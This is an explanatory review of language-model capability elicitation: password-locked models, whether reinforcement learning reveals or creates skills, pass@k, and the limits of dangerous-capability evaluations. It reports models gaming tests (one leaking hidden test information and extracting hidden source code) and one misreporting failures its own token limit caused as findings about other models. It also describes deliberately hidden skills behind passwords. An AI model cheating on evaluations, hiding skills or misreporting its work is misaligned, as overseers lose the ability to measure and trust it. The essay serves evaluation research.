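Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between *competence*, the knowledge or capacity a system has, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with infants, who drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, and so seem to know nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

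Language models have similar problems with test formats. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested models' English grammar in two ways. In the first, they showed a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better. In the second, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences and counted a success if the grammatical one was more probable. Models often did better on the second test. Answering the question requires an explicit judgment about sentences, which is a separate skill from keeping track of subjects and verbs. A researcher who used only the first test would have underestimated the models' grammar, and fine-tuning them to answer such questions could have looked like teaching them grammar.

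The same article describes a second case, involving nested clauses. People had outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those people had seen. The models' weights were the same in both tests, so the examples can't have created the skill by training.

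A network can also have a competence that doesn't appear in any output. Transformers trained on modular addition can form a general procedure while they still contain memorized answers, which reduce their accuracy on new sums until training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf treat this as interference with an existing competence. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, it is less clear that the network already has the capability, because at that stage there may be no prompt that gets it to solve new sums reliably.

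The distinction can be misused to excuse any failure. Firestone gives the counterexample of Nim, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised with people and taught sign language. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so a spoken test would have been unfair. Signing removed that obstacle, but Nim still learned only a small vocabulary and never acquired the grammar. Before blaming a failure on the test, researchers should identify the obstacle, remove it and check whether performance improves.

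### Skills behind a password

Researchers usually don't know beforehand whether a model has a hidden skill, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning revealed the skill or created it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills in models. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. In the programming task, for instance, a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights wrote good code when given the password and otherwise imitated the poor code of a model with 1 billion weights.

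They say that a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For translating single French words, a request to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French dictionary isn't. The password counts as reasonable because it contains no information about programming.

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a complete solution is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorize. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, while a program can be hundreds of symbols long.

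One demonstration probably did not teach the models to program or solve mathematical problems. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weaker model on a tenth of the 12,500 mathematics problems, with solutions from the strong model, and it remained very bad at them. This is only a rough comparison, because the weaker model was also smaller.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject also often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. On MMLU, this varied by subject. Apparently the training moved the models towards giving correct answers in general. But the locks may also have been fragile, because fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly improved the locked model on two of the four tasks, even though those answers contained no sign of the hidden skill.

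Elicitation was less reliable without good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced correct solutions to reward. A model that had learned to output random symbols when the password was absent never improved.

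Those mathematical skills were present, since the password brought them out. Failing to elicit a skill by reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the skill is absent, especially if the model almost never succeeded beforehand.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the skills were easy to recover only because fine-tuning had hidden them behind superficial bad behaviour, leaving the underlying model intact. They trained small transformers to apply simple functions to lists of digits. Some learned the functions before the lock was added, while others had the lock from the start of training. Those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

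Even so, these experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it usually is. Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained the models in the hidden skills, which may have made those skills unusually easy to bring out. They also did not try to defend the locks against fine-tuning, as a developer who wanted to hide a skill might.

### Measuring how near a skill was

If a model can learn a skill from one demonstration, or by changing only a few of its weights, most of what the skill requires must already have been in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports how much of the gain from full fine-tuning remains when only a few randomly chosen weights are trained. If a pretrained model scores 20% and full fine-tuning raises it to 60%, for example, a score of 40% recovers half the gain. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half,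 and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

A hundred weights can't hold much information. Even if each one stored a full 32 bits, they would hold 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. Collins and colleagues measured only about 5 bits per weight in recurrent networks, and at that rate 100 weights would hold about 500 bits. This is enough to select a behaviour the network can already produce, but very unlikely to be enough to describe how to solve mathematical problems in general.

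The interpretation of this result depends on what accounts for the gap. If half of the gap comes from learning the answer format, which explained most of the Qwen2.5 models' jump on MMLU, then changing a hundred weights may recover that half without affecting performance on the harder part of the task.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure the information directly. Researchers train the model on labelled examples in turn and record its loss on each label, in bits, before training on that label. The sum of these losses is the amount of information the labels supplied. Some of that information doesn't help with new examples, because even the finished model can't predict every label perfectly. Subtracting the loss that remains after training from each recorded loss, then adding up the results, gives the *excess description length*,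 the information that the model absorbed and can apply to new examples.

Suppose the final loss on two tasks is 0.5 bits per example. On the first task, the model's loss is 2.0 bits on the first example, 0.6 on the second and 0.5 from then on, so the total excess over the final loss is 1.5 + 0.1, or 1.6 bits. On the second task, the loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.5 over 150 examples, so the excess averages 0.75 bits and totals about 113. Both models end up equally accurate, but the second absorbed about 70 times as much information. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that this measure distinguishes revealing an existing skill from creating a new one, and that when the skill was already there, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

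Learning a skill from little fine-tuning data is evidence of an earlier capability only if the skill is complicated. A model can learn a new four-digit code from about 13 bits of information without having had the code before. The useful comparison is between the information that training supplied and the information that the skill requires, but for most skills researchers have no good estimate of the latter. Needing a lot of data doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the skill either, since the transformers with a lock from the start of training already had their skills but needed more data to show them.

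Sometimes a capability can be revealed without changing the weights. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies *base models*, which have had pretraining but no later training. Fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response brought its reasoning performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, two of them convey at most about 33 bits. The cues work because of associations in the pretraining data. When the researchers replaced an existing cue in that data with an arbitrary token, the new token came to trigger reasoning instead.

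By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, such a base model already had most of the capability that reinforcement learning seemed to give it. Two tokens contain no instructions for solving a problem, just as the password contained none for programming.

### One success in 256 attempts

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train models that reason through mathematics and code. In the simplest version, the model writes many solutions and receives a reward only for those with a correct final answer. Researchers agree that this raises scores but disagree about whether it creates new abilities.

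Much of the argument uses a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 1% on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

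In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) recounts that the base models were ahead once the number of attempts reached the hundreds, and that they could solve nearly all the problems that the trained versions could.

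For example, suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 95% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 57% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that found a similar loss of diversity.

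*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a more direct check. The researchers took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate with a single sample was 23.5%. On these problems, training made the model more reliable at something it could already do fairly often.

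Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why such training tends to amplify existing behaviour. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the base model during reinforcement learning. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability of a response y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

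q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the chance of a right answer changes as follows:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 7 in a billion |
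| 0.2 | 60% | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1 in 45,000 |

Fine-tuning can make a rare behaviour the usual one, which may look as if a new skill has suddenly appeared. Under the formula, a behaviour that is almost impossible at the start becomes slightly more likely but remains rare. In practice it doesn't get even this small increase, because training can reward only the responses that the model samples. The formula describes training that stays close to the base model, and Li and Liu accept that search, tools or new information can take a model further.

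### Why a lucky success settles little

A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any proof or program. Yue and colleagues' results are therefore not enough to show that the base models had all the capabilities already. Harding and Sharadin make this point with an imaginary model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of giving any answer, but it has hardly any capabilities.

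Even 256 attempts are enough for a model to get some answers right by guessing. A model that guesses among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing succeeds within 256 attempts 23% of the time. A test that checks only final answers counts these guesses as solutions. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar point about a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime but can't hit it on request.

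A 1% success rate on a hard proof is stronger evidence of ability than an accidental bullseye, because guessing is very unlikely to produce a valid proof. Researchers can distinguish ability from luck by examining the reasoning as well as the answer, or by applying Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. If the rare correct solutions change to match small changes in the problem, the model is probably solving the problem, though unreliably.

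Whether a 1% success rate is enough also depends on how the user picks an answer. If a program can check the solutions, a user who runs the model 256 times will get at least one correct solution 92% of the time. That figure measures the model and checker together. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the 256 answers, if any, are right.

Li and Liu ask whether a model can produce a behaviour within a practical budget, rather than whether the behaviour has any probability. They call the behaviours it can produce within that budget the model's *accessible support*. Training counts as elicitation if it makes accessible behaviours more frequent, and as creation if it makes new ones accessible. They admit that the boundary depends on the model, the sampling method and the budget. For example, a skill with a 1% success rate is accessible with a budget of 256 attempts but mostly inaccessible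 with a budget of five.

*What Outcome RL Buys* counts a problem the trained model solves as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Requiring finished attempts is sensible, because a model that runs out of tokens may have been on the way to a correct answer. But a base model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight times in 92% of cases, so eight failures can't distinguish a rare skill from an absent one. Even 256 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, and a poor prompt might explain all of them. Although this test can mistake rare skills for new ones, the study still concludes that this kind of training mostly helps models finish and answer reliably, and rarely lets them solve problems that the base model can't.

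### New skills from old parts

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning does create capabilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites *ProRL*, which claims that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which claims that models learn new skills by composing old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) agrees, arguing that training on simple subtasks the model can already solve lets it build complex chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. It also cites experiments on artificial tasks in which pass@k rose substantially after training, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found.

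As with five-digit answers, modest gains on each part can greatly raise the chance of getting the whole right, for example when a problem takes 20 independent steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | Almost 100% |

If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 60% to 95%, the model goes from almost never solving the problem in 256 attempts to solving it in about one attempt in three. Measured by pass@256, this is a new capability. If the base model starts at 80%, the same kind of improvement looks like elicitation, because the base model would usually have solved the problem within 256 attempts. In both cases, the model could already do each step some of the time before training.

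The dispute is therefore partly about whether "capability" refers to doing each step of a problem or to solving the whole problem. If a model could already do each step, the same training run can reveal those abilities and still create the ability to solve the whole problem. Researchers also disagree about the facts, because it is still unknown how often training on real mathematics and code lets a model solve whole problems that it couldn't solve before. The artificial tasks allow better control over what a model has learned beforehand, but they may not represent ordinary training.

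Training length probably explains some of the conflicting results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mostly taught models to format their answers consistently. When training continued for another 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring. Better formatting can't easily explain that rise, but it doesn't by itself show that the base model couldn't have solved the newly solved problems.

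Training on a stronger model's solutions seems to have a clearer effect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the dispute unresolved, reports that this training does raise pass@k. The difference may come from how much information each kind of training provides. A worked solution can contain steps that the student model would never have produced. A reward for a right or wrong answer conveys at most one bit per attempt, and only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. But those bits add up over millions of attempts, so a long enough run could in principle teach a model a great deal if it succeeds often enough at the start to earn some rewards.

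## What can an evaluation conclude about capabilities it did not elicit?

Someone who tests a finished model for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, usually has limited time, a fixed set of tasks and no control over how the developer trained the model. If the model succeeds, it can do the task, whether its training revealed or created the skill. If it fails, the tester learns only that this *elicitation* (the prompts, tools and extra training meant to bring out what a model can do) did not produce a success.

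A model that fails hundreds of times in testing may still succeed on rare occasions. If its true success rate is one in 100,000, a test of 300 attempts has only a 0.3% chance of including a success, while a million attempts by users would produce about ten successes.

Successes also need checking, because a model can pass a task by cheating. When METR (2026), a research organization that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 would score 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the tester discards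 the tasks where it cheated. METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated cheating.

Failures can also come from the test set-up. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with the benchmark operator's standard *harness*, and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its actions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the higher score.

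In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models real tasks from their research group, Epoch AI. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, set the token limit so low in a pilot experiment on other models that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' capabilities, although the token limit had caused them.

### From "we could not elicit it" to "users will not see it"

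When a model fails a test, developers want to conclude more than that one procedure failed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in actual use, such as the number of deliberate security holes it puts into a company's code. The developer builds a similar or easier test task, elicits the best performance it can, and extrapolates from the result.

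For a skill X, the step from "we could not elicit X" to "users will not see X" needs four premises:

1. **Effort.** The evaluators put in at least as much skill, time and computing power as any user will.
2. **Methods.** If the model had X, or needed only a little training to acquire it, the evaluators' methods would have brought it out.
3. **Tasks.** A model that fails the test tasks will also fail the real ones.
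4. **Later improvements.** Neither the model nor the techniques for using it will improve enough to change the result while the model is in use.

If each premise had an independent 90% chance of being true, all four would be true 66% of the time. But the premises aren't independent, since a team short of time will probably also try fewer methods.

Each way in which results depend on the training regime threatens one of these premises in particular:

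| What the result depends on | Premise threatened | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Effort | The evaluators fine-tune once and fail, but a user's fifth run succeeds |
| Learning rate and optimizer | Methods | Fine-tuning misses a narrow window, like the one for recall in Mamba |
| Order and format of examples | Methods | The skill appears only with a gradual schedule or a different way of writing the data |
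| Length and variety of inputs | Tasks | The test inputs are unlike the ones users will supply |
| Pretraining and further training | Later improvements | A small amount of new training makes a rare behaviour common |
| Size | Later improvements | A larger successor learns the skill reliably |

The premise about tasks is easier to defend if the test is easier than the real activity. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes a strategy based on this idea, in which evaluators look for *precursor* abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and the developer stops training or release if the model shows any. This assumes that the gap between the precursor and the full ability, in time and computing power, is large enough for someone to notice the precursor first. The Pythia models' sudden improvements between consecutive snapshots are a reason to doubt that assumption, although the skills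 involved were very simple.

### Which users does the test stand in for?

To satisfy the effort premise, a developer can hire a *red team* to act as malicious users. Redwood Research argues that 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber the likely lone attackers and are more skilled. But they can't match everyone who will work on a model with public weights.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as elicitation techniques improve, and restrict the model if the results become worrying. It can no longer restrict the model once it publishes the weights, so its evaluation before publication has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

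The kind of access users have also determines whether it matters if fine-tuning revealed a skill or created it. If users can fine-tune the model, they could also create a skill that the red team created, so the evaluation should count it. If users can only write prompts, counting a skill that fine-tuning created may exaggerate the risk. Redwood Research notes that a model trained directly on a test task may simply learn the task. Evaluators can choose training tasks that are less like the test, but this training is less likely to remove whatever was holding the model back.

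### Ordinary reasons why fine-tuning misses a skill

Much of the worry about elicitation is that models might not cooperate with their testers. Redwood Research gives several reasons why fine-tuning could fail to elicit a capability even when a model does cooperate.

Human demonstrations may not teach the model the strategy that suits it best. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. An agent trained to work like the humans might lose a habit that helped it. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and a handful may be too few.

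Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it does need a way to recognize good work. If the graders can't tell an excellent answer from a merely plausible one, training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Developers can partly compensate by putting more effort into grading, since a person can spend a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes. Training can also fail when there are too many strategies to search, because it can't reward one that the model never tries.

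Rare failures are another problem because training aims to lower the average loss across tasks. If a model does badly on two of 1,000 training tasks, fixing those two hardly changes the average, but the risk may depend on whether the model can do one of them.

A model might have a skill that is hard to train directly. Redwood Research imagines a recurrent model that learns during use by updating its memory. Its ability to learn from days of experience might happen to extend to a month. Developers could struggle to train it to learn from a month of experience directly, because gradient descent often fails to converge on very long sequences. Boesch and Wee's recall experiments showed this kind of problem on a small scale, and an evaluator who had tried only their fixed schedule on the longest sequences would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

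Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and suggests testing the methods on models with deliberately hidden skills, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. These tests can show that a method recovers performance the researchers already knew about, but not whether it would find a skill nobody has observed.

### What evaluators and developers do

Guidelines from METR (2024) recommend at least basic fine-tuning to help the model follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. Evaluators then look for failures that further work could easily fix. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and fails another 25 only because it writes its commands in the wrong format. With better elicitation, it could solve as many as 65. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure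 behave as it expected.

According to METR's summary of the method, evaluators may underestimate a model if an easily fixed weakness doesn't show up as a specific failure, and overestimate it if they excuse a failure that was real. In an example protocol from METR (2024), evaluators develop their elicitation on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, which keeps them from tailoring the prompts to the test. They also give each task a suitable token budget and number of runs.

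METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, but it had only ten days with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. That was apparently not enough time to resolve the fixable failures, and METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has for its own experiments. Researchers are supposed to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, check for differences between training and test data, and report both the methods that helped and those that didn't. The techniques range from better prompts to groups of models that criticize one another's answers. AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A result that requires many copies of a model working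 together may not apply to a novice using one chat window.

The version of the model that evaluators receive matters as much as their methods. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published summary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable for cybersecurity and biology. If Fable fails a cybersecurity test, the safeguards may be the cause, so evaluators can't assume Mythos would fail too.

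Developers have often done too little elicitation to conclude that a model lacks a capability. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an older review of their practices, quotes Anthropic's admission that some of its evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", including letting the model reason in steps and choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic believed the effect was small. The review listed training a model on tasks similar to the test as a bonus, but a reader replied that it is a key part of adequate safety testing.

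Another critique, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and found limited evidence that it did so. The critique, written by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate the risks if they don't test such versions.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their risk evaluations and to match what realistic misusers could achieve. These commitments address the premises about effort and methods. But a method is state of the art only in comparison with other evaluators' methods, which may all fail to elicit the same skill.

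### How much is still unelicited?

History suggests that current models have many capabilities nobody has found yet. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. Users discovered better prompts, built tools around models and learned to fine-tune them, and reasoning models later showed how much additional training could add. Companies now release new models so quickly that researchers have little time to explore each one. If techniques keep improving, in three years people will probably be able to get today's models to do things that no evaluation has found yet.

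AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. By that estimate, an evaluation with poor elicitation could produce results like those of a considerably smaller model.

The opposing argument is that large-scale reinforcement learning now does much of the elicitation that users once had to do with clever prompts, because developers train models extensively to solve tasks with checkable answers. Elaborate harnesses have sometimes improved results less than waiting a few months for a better model. Using far more computing power on each answer may still help, but the cost limits how many people can do it.

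Supporters of this view also propose a way to estimate the maximum size of the gap. They assume that better elicitation could raise a model's performance on messier tasks only as high as its performance on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. If a model scores 90% on checkable programming tasks and 50% on open-ended research tasks of similar difficulty, better elicitation could add at most 40 percentage points to the research score. But it is hard to decide which tasks are of similar difficulty, and the estimate misses skills that are poorly elicited on both kinds of task.

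The opposing argument, that a better set-up would add little, is convincing for programming and mathematics, where developers have strong commercial reasons to get the most out of their models. It is weaker for dangerous skills, which developers have less reason to train and which can be hard to grade. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with this argument, even for a model with extensive reinforcement learning. Both sides could be right about different tasks, so a single figure for "the elicitation gap" wouldn't be very useful.

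Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### The same two models in opposite orders

Just as the ranking of architectures changed with the training regime, the ranking of trained models can change with the test, even though their weights are fixed. Two evaluations from November 2026 ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in opposite orders.

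Hong (2026) describes a new round of Epoch AI's tests on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on the work tests measure how much of a grading scheme the work satisfies. Hong and colleagues explained in October that 65% is still a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

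The gap may be less precise than it looks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. With so few, one or two unusual results can move an average by several points.

The other evaluation, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested how reliably models do easy things, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. At least three of four people had solved each original. Each model answered every question six times.

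Their strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model answers question j correctly c_j times out of six, the score for the family is the product, over the four questions, of

C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. A question with six correct answers contributes 15/15, or 1. With five correct answers, it contributes 5/15. A single mistake in 24 answers therefore lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%, while ordinary accuracy falls only to 96%.

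| Model | Correct on one try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 18 models and Fable 5.2 came ninth, although Fable 5.2 ranked higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks.

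The amount of reasoning that testers allow can also change how models rank. GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18 points on the strict measure when Kelly and colleagues switched it from its highest setting to low effort, whereas Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed. At low effort, Neon led by about 12 points instead of trailing by almost 7.

These results also suggest that a model can fail a question even when it has the skill being tested. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, the mistakes were all on one question, whereas a model that lacked the skill should have failed most of the questions in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total. An evaluator who used only the difficult wording would have concluded that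 most of these models lacked a skill they could use almost perfectly with another wording.

Kelly and colleagues kept only exam questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had failed. This makes the questions a poor sample of everyday requests. By the end, the panel had three models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, which may have favoured OpenAI's newer models if models from the same company share weaknesses.

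A model's strengths also vary by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put the later GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

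### What should a capability report state?

Declare and Justify argues that developers should state the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them. For the inference from a failed test, a reader needs at least the following information:

- **The model.** The report should identify the exact checkpoint, the safeguards that were active and any differences from the version that users will get.
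- **The elicitation.** This includes the prompts, tools, harness, reasoning effort and token limit, along with the hours spent improving them. For fine-tuning, it also includes the data, the learning rates tried and the number of seeds.
- **The results.** Readers need the attempts and successes for each task, not just an average. They also need the number of refusals, unfinished answers, cheating attempts and failures judged fixable, with the score under each way of counting them.
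- **The tasks.** The report should explain how the evaluators chose the tasks, how well people do on them and why the results should carry over to real use.
- **The scope.** The conclusion should cover named kinds of users, with a stated budget and level of access, and list the changes that would call for a new test.

The claim "The model cannot break into corporate networks" meets none of these requirements. A checkable version would be: "Checkpoint C, without safeguards and with a command line and two million tokens per attempt, failed in all 300 attempts to break into 30 test networks. Five fine-tuning runs at each of three learning rates did not change this." Another team could repeat that test, or object that a determined attacker would use more than two million tokens.

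These details also help readers judge whether a result still applies after the model changes. If only the safeguards differ, the weights are the same, and the result for the less restricted version is the more cautious estimate of what both versions can do. If the developer has trained the model further, the tasks it failed need retesting, because a little training can make a rare success common. Earlier successes are more likely to still apply, but training on new tasks can erase earlier skills.

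Partial results can show improvement that a final score of zero would hide. Suppose the old checkpoint never completed an intrusion but completed the first of five steps in 10% of attempts. If the new checkpoint completes that step in 60% of attempts, the old failures are no longer a good guide to what it can do.

Applying an evaluation's results to a model retrained from new random weights requires more caution, even with the same data and settings, because individual skills can vary with the seed. A developer that has trained a large model only once has little evidence of how much its dangerous skills would vary between runs, so if that model fails a task, the developer can at most predict that a retrained one would fail too.
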